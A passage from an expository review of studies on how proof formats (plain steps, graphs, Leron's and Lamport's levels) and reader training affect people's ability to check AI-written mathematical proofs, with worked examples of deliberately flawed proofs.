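The published statistics also contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for differences between the four formats in verdicts, in finding the faulty step and in time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never agree to two decimal places, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors. The conclusions about verdicts and faulty steps can rest on the comparisons between pairs of formats, which have their own figures, but the claim of an overall difference in time has no such support.

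The errors came from a dataset in which researchers had deliberately made one step wrong, and the students could easily have solved the problems themselves. A model's own mistakes may fit more smoothly into the surrounding argument than these planted ones. An overseer who could not have written the argument cannot redo it and compare.

### Other trials of format

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about structure from an experiment with 50 people. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic in six formats, and planted one error in some of the solutions. Participants did best with plain step-by-step text, raising false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions and finding the faulty step in 95.5% of the wrong ones. The figures were 19.2% and 57.1% for solutions that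 began with a plan and then carried it out, and 20.8% and 90.5% for solutions that broke the problem into a series of smaller ones. Yet most participants preferred the plan format overall, and they most often chose the smaller-problems format for locating errors.

These differences rest on few judgements. Each participant checked one solution per format, so each format received 50 verdicts, covering right and wrong solutions together. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap between plain text and the plan format in finding the faulty step is too large for chance to produce easily. But participants saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could compare versions, which an overseer with a single argument can't do.

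The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because their plain formats differed. Zhou and colleagues used paragraphs, while Lim and colleagues used a list of steps. Both results fit the idea that dividing an argument into visible steps helps, but that adding a plan or outline gives readers more to read without making any step easier to check.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better controlled trial comparing a graph with text. In it, 204 people each answered 15 puzzles, read an AI system's reasoning and then answered again. The reasoning led to a wrong answer in five of the 15. Some participants read it as a graph of short statements that they could expand, and others read it as text with headings and bullet points. Both versions came from the same underlying argument, so the content did not differ.

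The graph helped on puzzles stated in words, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. Participants followed the AI system's wrong answers 14.4 percentage points less often and replaced a wrong answer with the right one 12.7 points more often. The benefit appeared only on hard puzzles, not easy ones, as cognitive load theory predicts, although the direct test of that difference was not quite significant for overall accuracy of trust (p = 0.068).

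On visual puzzles, where people had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes, the graph made checking less accurate. Participants rejected correct reasoning more often (by 18.6 points) and corrected errors less often (by 23.3 points). Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph turned shapes into abstract statements, which readers had to match with the picture while also following the graph. The split-attention effect would predict the same. Participants given the graph also spent less time on each visual puzzle, 28.2 seconds against 36.7 with text, and rated it more helpful. On verbal puzzles, where the graph helped, they found it less satisfying than text.

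Some of the graph's benefit may come from making people stricter. Wang and colleagues found that, among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the graph produced a larger drop in acceptance of wrong reasoning but also a larger rise in rejection of correct reasoning. In signal detection theory, such a shift can be a change of threshold with little or no gain in sensitivity.

A graph can also make reading easier without improving understanding. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges several models' reasoning into one graph, tested people on which points a set of AI-generated attempts relied on and where they diverged. Participants answered 82% of the questions correctly with the graph, 82% with the attempts listed beside vote counts, and 79% with a transcript of the models debating. None of these differences was significant. The graph took the least effort, 0.9 points less than the list on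 a five-point scale. The experiment measured comprehension, so it provides no evidence about whether the graph helps people catch errors.

### Length, and what a layout hides

The trial by Friedman and colleagues suggests that medium-length explanations are best for catching errors, but the evidence is weak. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI-written answers to critical-thinking questions, seven of them wrong. They sorted the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long.

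| Length | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 21% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and they give a d′ of about 1.0 for medium answers, 0.3 for long ones and −0.1 for short ones. Readers of short answers were no better than chance at telling right from wrong. But each question came with an answer of only one length, so there were only two or three wrong answers at each length, seven in all. One unusually obvious error among the medium answers could produce the whole pattern. The errors were also unusual, because the researchers reversed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so a reader had to notice that the last line contradicted the rest. Cognitive load theory does not imply a best word count, since the effect of extra words depends on whether they supply something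 the reader would otherwise have to work out.

A layout that makes one question easier to answer can make another harder. *VERA* (2026) describes a dashboard for assessing AI systems against the European Union's AI Act. Ten people answered 42 of 60 questions correctly with the dashboard and 27 of 60 with the raw files. Nine of the ten could count the verdicts in each category with the dashboard, compared with one using the files. But only three could count the tests that had been run, compared with seven using the files, because the dashboard grouped the tests under the legal requirements and the files listed them line by line. Although the participants were looking things up rather than checking reasoning, an outline of a proof can similarly make the plan easy to inspect while hiding the line with the error.

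Layout also can't help with text that people skip. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their answer. Responses to an instruction hidden in the explanations as an attention test showed that the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, so people can benefit from an AI system's advice without checking its reasoning.

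## Getting the reader to explain each step

Readers who have to explain a step themselves can't skip the explanation, as they could if it were written on the page. Education researchers have long studied people who explain a text to themselves as they read. Most wanted to know whether these readers learn more, rather than whether they catch more errors, but the mechanism the researchers propose is relevant to both.

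### Worked examples and what they leave out

A worked example is a problem with its full solution. Beginners often learn more by studying worked examples than by solving the same problems unaided. Cognitive load theorists call this the worked-example effect. They argue that searching for a solution uses up working memory and leaves little for learning the method.

Chi, Bassok and colleagues note in *Self-Explanations* that students who have studied an example often can't solve a slightly different problem. They suspected that the cause was what examples leave out. In one textbook example, a block hangs from three strings that meet in a knot. The solution tells the student to treat the knot as "the body" but doesn't give the reason, which is that the three forces meet there and must cancel.

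In this experiment, published in 1989, eight students with no college physics studied three such examples and said what they understood after each line. They then attempted 19 problems. The four best solvers averaged 82% and the other four 46%. While studying, the better solvers had justified steps about 15 times per example, by stating when a step applies, what follows from it or what it is for. The others had done so about three times, and a third of their explanations only described the diagram. Before the examples, both groups could state about the same amount of Newton's laws, so the better solvers had not simply started with more of the relevant physics. The better solvers also judged more accurately what they had and hadn't understood.

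Sorting eight students by their scores afterwards can't show that explaining caused the better results. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues tested whether it does. They prompted fourteen eighth-grade pupils to explain each of 101 sentences about blood circulation, while ten others read the passage twice. The pupils who explained improved more between the first test and the last.

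Researchers call the benefit of explaining each step to oneself the self-explanation effect. According to an account quoted by the British Psychological Society, explaining makes learners fill in missing information and revise their understanding when it conflicts with what they already know. In a proof, the missing information is mostly warrants, the general rules that justify the steps, and writing a warrant down lets the reader test it. But a reader who trusts the author may invent a reason for a false step and feel surer of it than before.

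Chi and colleagues argue that a text that supplied every missing reason would be absurdly long. It might also teach readers less than explaining the steps themselves. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out that the early experiments compared explaining with having no explanation at all, so students might have learned just as much from reading someone else's explanations. Its preliminary results suggest that an instructor's explanations help students less than their own.

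A meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues found that prompting learners to explain material to themselves had an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023) breaks this down by type of prompt. Prompts to justify something, which are the most like checking, averaged 0.42 over 20 studies, while prompts to explain a concept averaged 0.87 over 13. Prompts to predict the next step had the largest effect, 1.37, but only one study tried them. The studies differed in their pupils, subjects and tests, so this ranking is only suggestive. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found a small to moderate benefit straight after the lesson, but much less evidence that the benefit reliably appears in classrooms or lasts.

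### Twenty minutes of training

Hodds and colleagues tested whether a short set of slides could teach students to explain proofs to themselves. A reader following the slides identifies the main idea after each line, explains the line using earlier lines or their own knowledge, and raises a question whenever something seems to contradict what they think.

The slides contrast explaining a step with two similar habits, paraphrasing it and reporting a feeling of understanding. Given a proof that 3.14 is a rational number because it equals 314/100, a reader who says that 314 and 100 are whole numbers is only paraphrasing the word "integers", and one who says "OK, I understand" is only reporting a feeling. A reader who explains the step says that the proof uses 314 and 100 because their ratio is 3.14, and that 628 and 200 would have worked too.

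In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 76 mathematics students to take the training, which lasted about 20 minutes, or to read a passage on the history of triangles. All the students then read a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, commented aloud on each line and took a test with the proof in front of them. Trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 and the others averaged 14.2, a difference of 0.950 standard deviations. The training group had more first-year students, who scored lowest overall, so that imbalance probably doesn't explain the advantage.

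Both groups talked through the proof, so talking alone can't account for the result. The training led students to give about twice as many real explanations as the other group (11.5 against 5.8), including nearly twice as many that drew on a definition or theorem not written in the proof (6.0 against 3.2). The number of false explanations did not differ significantly between the groups.

The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students, who now read silently. The trained students moved their eyes between lines more often than the control group, as mathematicians do. Their eyes paused for 301 milliseconds on average, compared with 276 for the control group, and longer pauses usually go with harder thinking. The trained students scored 7.56 out of 10, compared with 5.56 for the control group, but did not spend significantly longer on the proofs.

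The third experiment took place in ordinary lectures, where 107 first-year students spent 15 minutes on either a training booklet or one about time management. The trained students' advantage shrank to 0.41 standard deviations on a test the same day and 0.35 on a test of a different proof 20 days later. The effect is significant across the two tests combined, but the later test alone would fall just short of significance (p is about 0.07, calculated from the published effect size), so there is weaker evidence that the benefit lasts than that there is any benefit at all.

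### Proofs that explain themselves

Roy and colleagues tested the opposite approach, which gives readers the explanations. An e-Proof shows a proof on a series of screens. Each screen highlights some lines with boxes and arrows and offers a short recording of a lecturer explaining them. Students liked e-Proofs and believed they helped.

In the first study, 21 students spent 15 minutes with an e-Proof of a theorem in real analysis, and 28 spent the same time with the printed proof. The groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards. Two weeks later, the e-Proof group's score had dropped by 2.8 points out of 18, compared with 1.3 for the printed-proof group.

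An overseer decides soon after reading, so forgetting matters less than it does for a student, and the immediate result is more relevant. That result showed no sign that an expert's commentary on the proof improved understanding, but the study used only one proof and 49 students, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

An eye-tracking study of 34 students suggests why the commentary did not help. Their eyes paused for about 300 milliseconds on average when they read an ordinary proof or listened to a recording, but for 287 milliseconds when they read an e-Proof with the sound off. Roy (2014), in *Evaluating novel pedagogy in higher education*, concludes that the extra help let students "take a back seat". But with the sound off, they may simply have been rereading lines they had just heard explained, which would take less effort.

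An AI system that talks an overseer through its proof provides something like an e-Proof. The overseer may finish feeling well informed without having worked out why any step follows.

### Examples that contain errors

Some teachers give students wrong solutions to explain. Große and Renkl, in *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples* (2007), tried this with probability problems. Learners who knew a fair amount became better at solving unfamiliar problems when they studied both right and wrong solutions, while those who knew little did better with right solutions only. Marking the errors helped those who knew little but made no real difference to the others, who could find the errors themselves.

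This suggests that training for overseers should start with marked errors and remove the marks as the trainee improves, because outside training nothing will show an overseer whether a proof contains an error or where to look for it.

### Trying a proof on numbers

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lets readers test a written proof on numbers they choose. An AI system first writes a version of the proof in Lean that follows the original step by step. A second AI system links each written step to the matching Lean code. When the reader chooses a number, Lean calculates the values at every step and the page displays them under the text. The interface also works out which steps depend on which by comparing what Lean has established before and after each one. It correctly recovered 19 of 22 dependencies on the one proof for which the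 researchers report a count.

One of their proofs shows that if x is an integer above 2, then x² − 1 is not prime. Let n = x² − 1, which factors as r × s, where r = x − 1 and s = x + 1. Since x is above 2, both r and s are greater than 1. Multiplying r > 1 by s gives n > s. So s is a factor of n strictly between 1 and n, and n is not prime.

| | x = 5 | x = 2 | x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = x² − 1 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
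| n = r × s | 4 × 6 | 1 × 3 | (−4) × (−2) |
| r > 1 | true | false | false |
| s > 1 | true | true | false |
| n > s | true | false | true |
| n is not prime | true | false | true |

At x = 2 the factorisation still works, but r is 1, so the step r > 1 fails. The proof can't establish that n > s, and in fact n and s are both 3, which is prime. This shows the reader what the condition "above 2" is for. At x = −3 the proof fails at the same step, although n is 8, which is not prime. A failed step shows only that this proof does not cover the case, and the conclusion may still be true.

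Sixteen computer science students each studied two pairs of theorems for 15 minutes a pair, one pair with this interface and the other with plain text and the Gemini chatbot. They then answered questions from memory, averaging 2.59 out of 3 for correctness with the interface and 1.67 with the chatbot. An instructor who did not know which tool they had used preferred the proof descriptions written after using the interface in 77.5% of comparisons for one theorem and 90% for the other. In one case, the instructor said the better answer used precise notation, so part of the preference may reflect how students wrote rather than what they understood.

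Students did about equally well with the interface and the chatbot when putting a proof's scrambled steps back in order. Thirteen of the 16 preferred the interface. On average, the students tried 10.8 examples with the interface and asked the chatbot 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that being able to try examples quickly may have mattered more than the link to Lean, although they argue that the link made that speed possible. The proofs were short and algebraic, and the researchers had to adjust their instructions to the AI systems several times to prepare one pair. They also warn that if the interface shows wrong working, readers may trust it too much because of the formal proof behind it.

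### Whether explaining helps people catch errors

None of these experiments on reading proofs had people separate correct proofs from incorrect ones, so none measured a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Better comprehension scores are encouraging because some of the questions require readers to supply a warrant. In the first training experiment, for example, readers had to explain why 3 can't divide a certain number, given that it doesn't divide part of it. But readers can tell from the question that the step holds and needs a reason, while an overseer has to decide both.

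The published materials of two of the studies contain mistakes of their own. In one of the proofs that Hodds and colleagues used, the appendix has 4a where the algebra needs 4j. The mistake in *Explorable Proofs* is more instructive. The second theorem in the same pair says that xⁿ + 1 is not prime when x is above 1 and n is an odd number above 1. Its proof relies on an alternating sum being greater than 1. For x = 2 and n = 5, the sum is

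16 − 8 + 4 − 2 + 1 = 11

The printed reason is that each positive term in 16 − 8 + 4 − 2 + 1 is at least 1, so the sum is too. That doesn't follow, because the subtracted terms can bring the total below 1. In 4 − 8 + 1, for example, every positive term is at least 1, but the total is −3. A sound argument groups the terms as (16 − 8) + (4 − 2) + 1. Both brackets are positive, so the sum is at least 1.

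Trying numbers would never expose this mistake, because the sum is greater than 1 for every permitted x and n. A reader who had to state the reason as a general rule would have a better chance of catching it, but they might still fill in the correct argument without saying so and accept the step. Neither team reports whether any participant noticed the mistake in its materials.

The closest evidence on error detection comes from Selden and Selden's 2003 interviews. Students caught more errors after they reread the arguments and answered questions that in effect asked them to explain. None of them ended up rejecting the correct proof, so they had not simply become stricter. But the study had no comparison group that reread the arguments without questions.

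A direct test would not need many readers. Researchers could give half of a group the 20-minute training, then ask everyone to judge a mix of right and wrong proofs. If untrained readers caught 48% of the wrong proofs, as Inglis and Alcock's first-year students did, a standard calculation suggests that detecting a rise to 68% would take about 92 verdicts on wrong proofs in each half, or roughly 31 readers per half judging three wrong proofs each. The test would need somewhat more readers than this because verdicts from the same reader are not independent, and it would need enough right proofs to measure false alarms.

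### Designs for an overseer, and what they cost

Training the reader takes the least effort of the options. A single session takes 15 to 20 minutes, works for any proof, and added no measurable reading time in the eye-tracking experiment. The slides would need one change for checking, because they have readers explain why a line holds, which assumes that it does. A more neutral prompt would be "What general rule would make this follow, and is that rule true?"

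An interface can also have readers give their own reason for a step before it shows the author's. In the proof about x² − 1, it would pause at n > s and have the reader explain how that follows from r > 1. A good answer is that multiplying both sides by s preserves the inequality because s is positive. The written proof leaves out the need for s to be positive, although it has just shown that s > 1. The interface would then show the author's reason, and the reader would look into any disagreement. This order keeps the reader from accepting the author's reason without thinking it through, much as some systems make people commit to an answer before they see an AI system's advice. None of these studies tested whether this order helps readers detect errors, and readers whose own reasons are faulty could raise more false alarms.

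Longer proofs take more time to explain. In the 1989 physics study, the better solvers spent 5.6 minutes longer on each example than the others. One of the examples has 19 lines, which suggests that explaining aloud adds about 18 seconds per line. At that rate, a proof with 1,000 inferences would take five more hours. Writing the reasons down would take longer. At a minute per step, a 40-step proof would need 40 minutes of writing, so an overseer would probably have to reserve this method for the steps on which most of the argument depends.

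Trying a case where the theorem is false takes less time and can expose an invalid argument. For example, x² − 1 is never prime for whole numbers x above 2, but it is prime at x = 2, so at least one step of any proof must fail there. If the overseer works through the proof with x = 2 and every step seems to hold, the proof never used the condition that x is above 2 and must contain an error. This takes a few minutes by hand for a short algebraic proof, or seconds with a tool like Explorable Proofs once someone has prepared the Lean version. The method needs a theorem that is false without one of its conditions and a case simple enough to calculate, which many research proofs don't offer.

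## Proofs written in levels, from outline to detail

An overseer who can't closely examine every step of a long proof has to choose which steps to focus on. That choice is easier when the author separates the proof's plan from its details. The mathematics educator Uri Leron and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport each proposed writing proofs in levels, with an outline at the top and the details below.

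### Leron's levels

*Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) describes the proof format that Leron published in 1983. Level 1 summarises the main ideas, Level 2 explains how to carry out each of them, and lower levels fill in the details. Between levels the author can add an "elevator", a passage that explains why the proof takes the approach it does.

One of Leron's examples is a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, the theorem that Hodds and colleagues used in their first experiment. Level 1 assumes that there are only finitely many such primes and derives a contradiction from a number M, not yet constructed, that none of them divides but that must have a prime factor of the same kind. The elevator explains how to find M. A natural first guess is 4 times the product of all these primes, plus 1, but that number leaves remainder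 1 and may have no prime factor of the right kind. Adding 3 instead of 1 guarantees such a factor but makes M divisible by 3, so 3 is left out of the product. Level 2 confirms that the resulting M works. The ordinary version of the proof introduces M without this explanation.

Leron wanted students to understand proofs better. He thought the level-by-level format suited long, complicated proofs, but wrote that he knew of no way to prove or disprove its merits.

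### Lamport's procedure

Lamport (1993), in *How to Write a Proof*, was more concerned with errors. He worked on algorithms in which several processes run at once, and their proofs are shallow but full of details. In an online note about *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that with ordinary lemmas and prose he couldn't keep track of what he had already proved. His procedure is roughly as follows:

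1. State the theorem's assumptions and its goal, and number the assumptions.
2. Write the proof as a numbered list of claims. The last one is "Q.E.D.", which stands for the goal itself.
3. Under each claim, give a justification that names every assumption, earlier step and theorem it uses.
4. If a justification isn't obvious, replace it with its own numbered list, so that step 2.3 is the third step in the proof of step 2.
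5. Continue until the claims at the bottom, the leaves, are obvious, and then go one level further.

Some steps add a temporary assumption, such as "n is negative". The author can use the assumption and anything derived from it only within that step, so readers know where it stops applying, which they often have to guess in a prose proof.

In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), Lamport shows why the Q.E.D. step matters, using a proof from Michael Spivak's *Calculus* that a function with a positive derivative throughout an interval is increasing there. Spivak picks two points a < b in the interval and ends with f(b) > f(a), leaving the reader to add that a function is increasing when this holds for any such pair. In Lamport's format, the last step, Q.E.D., has to be the theorem's own claim, so the writer must state that definition.

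The restructured proof still had a gap. It used the mean value theorem, which requires a continuous function, without explaining why f is continuous. Lamport exposes gaps like this by imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every claim. By 2011 he had come to see readability and rigour as separate goals. Structure makes a proof easier to follow, but an author also has to be suspicious of every step to remove errors.

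### A false proof in both formats

Consider the claim that if 12 divides n², where n is a whole number, then 12 divides n. Here is a proof in prose:

> Suppose 12 divides n². Then 3 and 4 both divide n², so 3 and 4 both divide n. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, 12 divides n.

The claim is false. If n is 6, then n² is 36, which 12 divides, but 12 does not divide 6. In Leron's format the same argument might read:

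> **Level 1.** We show that 3 and 4 both divide n. Since they have no common factor, 12 divides n.
>
> **Between levels.** We use 3 and 4 because they have no common factor, which lets us deal with each separately.
>
> **Level 2.** Since 12 divides n², so do 3 and 4. Because 3 divides n², it also divides n. Similarly, 4 divides n.

The plan in Level 1 is sound, because 12 divides any number that is divisible by both 3 and 4. A reader who stops there misses the error in the last sentence of Level 2.

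Lamport's format requires a reason for each step. The relevant fact, called the prime rule here, is that any prime that divides n² also divides n.

> Assume: (a) n is a whole number; (b) 12 divides n².
>
> Prove: 12 divides n.
>
> 1. 3 divides n² and 4 divides n². Proof: by (b), since 3 and 4 divide 12.
> 2. 3 divides n. Proof: by step 1 and the prime rule, since 3 is prime.
> 3. 4 divides n. Proof: by step 1 and the prime rule, since 4 is prime.
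> 4. Q.E.D. Proof: by steps 2 and 3, since 3 and 4 have no common factor.

The error is now a plain statement that 4 is prime, which a reader can reject without knowing anything about the divisors of squares. If 4 divides n², it follows only that 2 divides n, so the correct conclusion is that 6 divides n.

A careless author could still write "by step 1 and the prime rule" under step 3 and leave out the words about 4. Adding another level would expose the problem, because the author would have to prove "4 is prime" as step 3.1 and could not. Lamport also forbids the phrase "this case is similar to the previous one" and asks authors to find the general fact that covers both cases. Here that fact would have to be that any number that divides n² also divides n, which is false because 4 divides 2² but not 2.

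Testing numbers is quicker than either format for a claim this simple, since 6 is the smallest positive n that meets the condition. The formats matter more when examples are hard to calculate.

### Lamport's evidence

Lamport's main evidence is his own experience. While preparing a class, he expanded a half-page proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem from a well-known topology textbook. The theorem says that if each of two sets can be paired off with part of the other, then the two whole sets can be paired off with each other. He had written five pages before he realised that the textbook's proof was wrong. About twenty years later, he reread the proof several times without finding the error, but found it within minutes of starting to rewrite the proof in levels.

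Lamport first tried the format on ordinary theorems in a paper with Martín Abadi. When the two rewrote its proofs in levels, they found a serious mistake in almost every one, although the theorems were correct. In their next project, they repeatedly sketched a convincing proof on the blackboard, then discovered while writing it out in levels that the conjecture was false.

These stories have no comparison group, and any slow, careful rewriting might have exposed the same mistakes. One mathematician who tried the format on the textbook proof found the error only when he typed up his version to send to Lamport, and the exercise took him hours. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022), Lamport accepts that writing in levels can help an author avoid errors but can't guarantee that a proof has none.

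People also found all of these errors while writing. An overseer usually receives a finished proof, so if an AI system writes it in levels, any benefit of the writing goes to the system. The overseer could get some of that benefit by rewriting a doubtful passage in levels, but this would take much longer than reading it.

Lamport's concern about published mathematics also rests on little evidence. In 1993 he wrote that perhaps a third of papers in mathematical journals contain mistakes. He explains in *Errors in Proofs* that he based the figure on 51 reviews by one unusually careful mathematician, George Bergman, and judged that 17 of the reviewed papers contained an error. Even if those papers were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly half.

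### A controlled test of Leron's format

Fuller and colleagues ran a randomised test with 300 mathematics students from 50 leading American departments. Each student read one of two proofs online, then answered questions about it without being able to return to the proof. One proof was of Leron's theorem about primes, and the other used calculus to show that x³ + 5x = 3x² + sin x has no solution except zero. A third of the students read an ordinary version, a third read it in levels, and a third read it in levels after an explanation of the format. The explanation made no significant difference to the scores, so the researchers combined the two groups that had read in levels.

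| Question | Calculus, ordinary (67 students) | Calculus, levels (135) | Primes, ordinary (33) | Primes, levels (65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better summary | 63% | 76% | 67% | 74% |
| Use the idea in a new setting | 61% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Explain how claims are justified or used | 85% | 84% | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69% | 78% | 91% | 63% |

Only two of the differences were statistically significant. Students who read the calculus proof in levels were better at picking a summary of it (p = 0.043), which is weak evidence in a study with nine comparisons. Students who read the prime proof in levels were worse at applying it to an example. Fuller and colleagues report p = 0.034 for this, but their percentages imply about 0.004, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

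The questions about justification are the closest to checking, and levels did not help students answer them. This is some evidence against the idea that an outline makes errors easier to see, but neither proof contained an error, so the experiment did not measure how often students detect them. The students also had to answer from memory and were new to the format. The results are little evidence about Lamport's format, because Leron's format doesn't require authors to name the facts behind each step.

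Interviews with 18 other students suggest why levels might not help. Fourteen complained that the proofs "jumped around". One had forgotten claim 2c by the time the proof referred back to it, and drew arrows between the parts to keep track. Cognitive load theory predicts this strain on working memory when related pieces of text are far apart. Some students liked the summary in Level 1, but others couldn't understand it until they had read Level 2. Fuller and colleagues suspect that a summary helps mainly when the reader already knows the technique. If so, an outline will help specialists more than the non-expert overseers who need it most.

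As with other layouts, students' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Of those who had read the explanation of the format, 33 liked the format and 21 didn't. Of those who hadn't read it, 20 liked the format and 37 didn't, but this group scored higher on seven of the nine questions.

Teachers in schools and universities have also tried structured derivations, a related format from Finland that Ralph-Johan Back helped develop. They have used it mainly to teach students to reason mathematically rather than to check other people's arguments.

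### Objections and replies

Lamport writes that he can't recall any objection to his format that had a rational basis. That is unfair to some of the objections, at least one of which has some support from the complaints about jumping around.

The most common complaint is length. Lamport's first rewrite of Spivak's four-sentence proof takes about 40% more space, and a reader who wants every detail will need far more. He replies that the extra length is mostly detail that the original should have had, and that readers can skip it. One referee of a paper by Lamport found some of its long proofs tedious and objected that they didn't separate trivial manipulations from surprising steps. None of the paper's first reviewers had read the proofs, so the editor found another referee to read them. That referee thought that levels might be the only way to make such a long proof both detailed and readable.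 The two referees wanted different things from the paper, and Lamport had already noticed in 1993 that readers who were looking for errors liked the format much more than those who wanted to skim.

Another complaint is that a list of small steps hides the main idea. Lamport suggests putting an informal sketch before the proof, or before the proof of any step. This answers the objection but brings back some of the risk in Leron's Level 1, because a reader can find the sketch convincing and read no further.

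A proof written in levels is also awkward to read on paper. If each step's proof comes directly below it, the steps of the outline can end up pages apart. If all the details come after the outline, readers have to jump back and forth, as Fuller's students did. Lamport expected electronic documents to solve this by letting readers show or hide the proof of each step.

Deciding where the detail should stop is harder. Lamport says that when a proof is meant to convince someone else, the right amount of detail depends on the reader, and a beginner needs more than a mathematician. In *A Browsable Format for Proof Presentation*, Grundy argues that no author can suit every reader and proposes letting readers choose how much detail to see. An AI that judges a step obvious may know far more mathematics than the overseer. The AI may also be wrong, since an author who has just proved that 3 divides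 n could easily find it obvious that 4 divides n.

### Language models that write in levels

In *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, Zhou and Tripakis (2025) had language models produce proofs in TLA+, a formal language whose proofs follow Lamport's format. The model breaks a goal into smaller claims, and a program checks that the claims together imply the goal. The program then tries to prove each claim. If it can't prove one, the model breaks that claim down further.

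Researchers tested six language models on 93 mathematical theorems and 26 about distributed computer systems. When the models worked in levels, breaking each theorem into smaller claims, they proved 54% to 59% of the mathematical theorems, compared with 0% to 29% when they wrote whole proofs at once. Much of that gap came from syntax errors, since at most 20% of the whole proofs were valid TLA+, compared with 64% to 87% of the breakdowns. With only simple automatic hints and no language model, the checking program proved 49.5% of the mathematical theorems, so the models' breakdowns added at most about ten percentage points. These were 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current ones would probably do much better.

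The quality of the breakdowns matters more to an overseer than the success rates. Some breakdowns included trivial claims that the proof did not need, such as 97 × 97 × 97 = 912,673. In another, one of the two smaller claims restated the original goal in a logically equivalent form. Such a proof looks like progress, but all the difficulty is still in that claim, and a reader who opened only the other one would learn almost nothing.

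Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach for Lean in their system LEAP, which doesn't need a model specially trained for proving. LEAP stores its work as a graph of goals. A goal can be broken down into smaller goals in several ways, and proving every smaller goal in one breakdown is enough to prove the original. The graph can't contain loops, so no claim can support itself.

### Expanding a step on request

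In the electronic documents that Lamport imagined, the author writes every level in advance. A language model can instead write a new level when the reader asks for it. This removes most of the burden of length and lets a beginner and a specialist start from the same outline. But the model writes the new text after it has presented the proof, and that text may introduce an error or hide one in the original.

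Suppose an overseer asks why 4 divides n in the false proof. A model might generate the explanation that 4 divides n², so n is even and equals 2k for some k, and therefore n² = 4k², which 4 divides. Each step is true, but the conclusion is that 4 divides n², which the overseer already knew. The overseer has to notice that the explanation doesn't prove that 4 divides n. Lamport's Q.E.D. rule helps because it requires the explanation to end with "4 divides n" and a reason for it.

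An expansion can also justify a step with a different argument from the author's. In one test by Kambhamettu and colleagues, the written proof that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n factored the expression into (n + 1)(n − 1), while the AI-written Lean version replaced n with 2k + 1. If the new argument is valid, the step is still true, but the overseer hasn't checked the author's argument, which may contain a mistake that the author repeats elsewhere. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) requires an explanation of a step to follow the method stated in the text.

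People may also not ask for justifications. In the experiment by Kambhamettu and colleagues, only nine of the students' 44 questions to the chatbot concerned the proof's structure, such as its steps or assumptions, and six of those came from one student. The students were preparing for a quiz, not looking for errors, so an overseer might ask more. Still, an overseer who has to request each justification can easily accept a step without seeing its justification.

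### What a partial check establishes

Suppose an overseer checks steps 1, 2 and 4 of the false proof in Lamport's format. All three are sound, and the theorem is still false. Checking some of a proof's leaves doesn't show that the others are sound, and the proof fails if any leaf fails. Sound leaves may give some reassurance if the overseer picked them at random, but much less if the overseer picked the ones that were easiest to understand.

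The steps that combine results also need checking. If 12 divides n², then both 2 and 6 divide n. An author might then conclude that 12 divides n because 2 × 6 = 12, but this doesn't follow, since 2 and 6 have a common factor. In Lamport's format, the faulty inference is the proof of the Q.E.D. step, which a hurried reader could easily skip as a formality.

A partial check therefore supports only a conditional conclusion, such as "12 divides n, provided that step 3 holds". Lamport's format makes the condition easy to state because each justification names the facts it uses. An overseer who can't judge step 3 can send it, with step 1 and the prime rule, to a number theorist, who can reject it without reading the rest of the proof.

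## Showing the reader where the difficulty lies

A proof in Lamport's format shows what each step depends on, but not which steps are routine and which were hard to work out. An overseer with time to check only a few steps needs to know that too. Mathematicians usually convey it in the prose around the steps. They give the plan, say which idea is new, compare the result with earlier ones, and explain the hard parts in more detail.

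### What a good write-up adds

In a 1994 passage that Tao quotes, the geometer William Thurston wrote that mathematicians should judge their work by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". The profession has not always rewarded such work. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls G. H. Hardy's verdict that exposition "is work for second-rate minds" and argues that the best jobs still go to whoever proves the hardest theorems.

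Thurston was concerned with understanding, but the same habits can also help a reader find errors. A plan lets the reader notice when a part is missing. Naming the new idea separates it from steps borrowed from published proofs, which other readers have already checked. Comparing a result with earlier work can expose an implausibly strong claim, such as a minor lemma that would settle a famous open problem. Explaining the hard step in more detail gives the reader the justifications they are least likely to find alone.

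### Tao's argument about smoothness

According to Tao, AI-written proofs have nearly perfect spelling, grammar and formatting, but they often treat trivial steps at length and rush through or even obscure the most interesting part. They also often lack an overview and links to earlier work. Tao expects AI systems to get better at exposition, but warns that a proof can be so smooth that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

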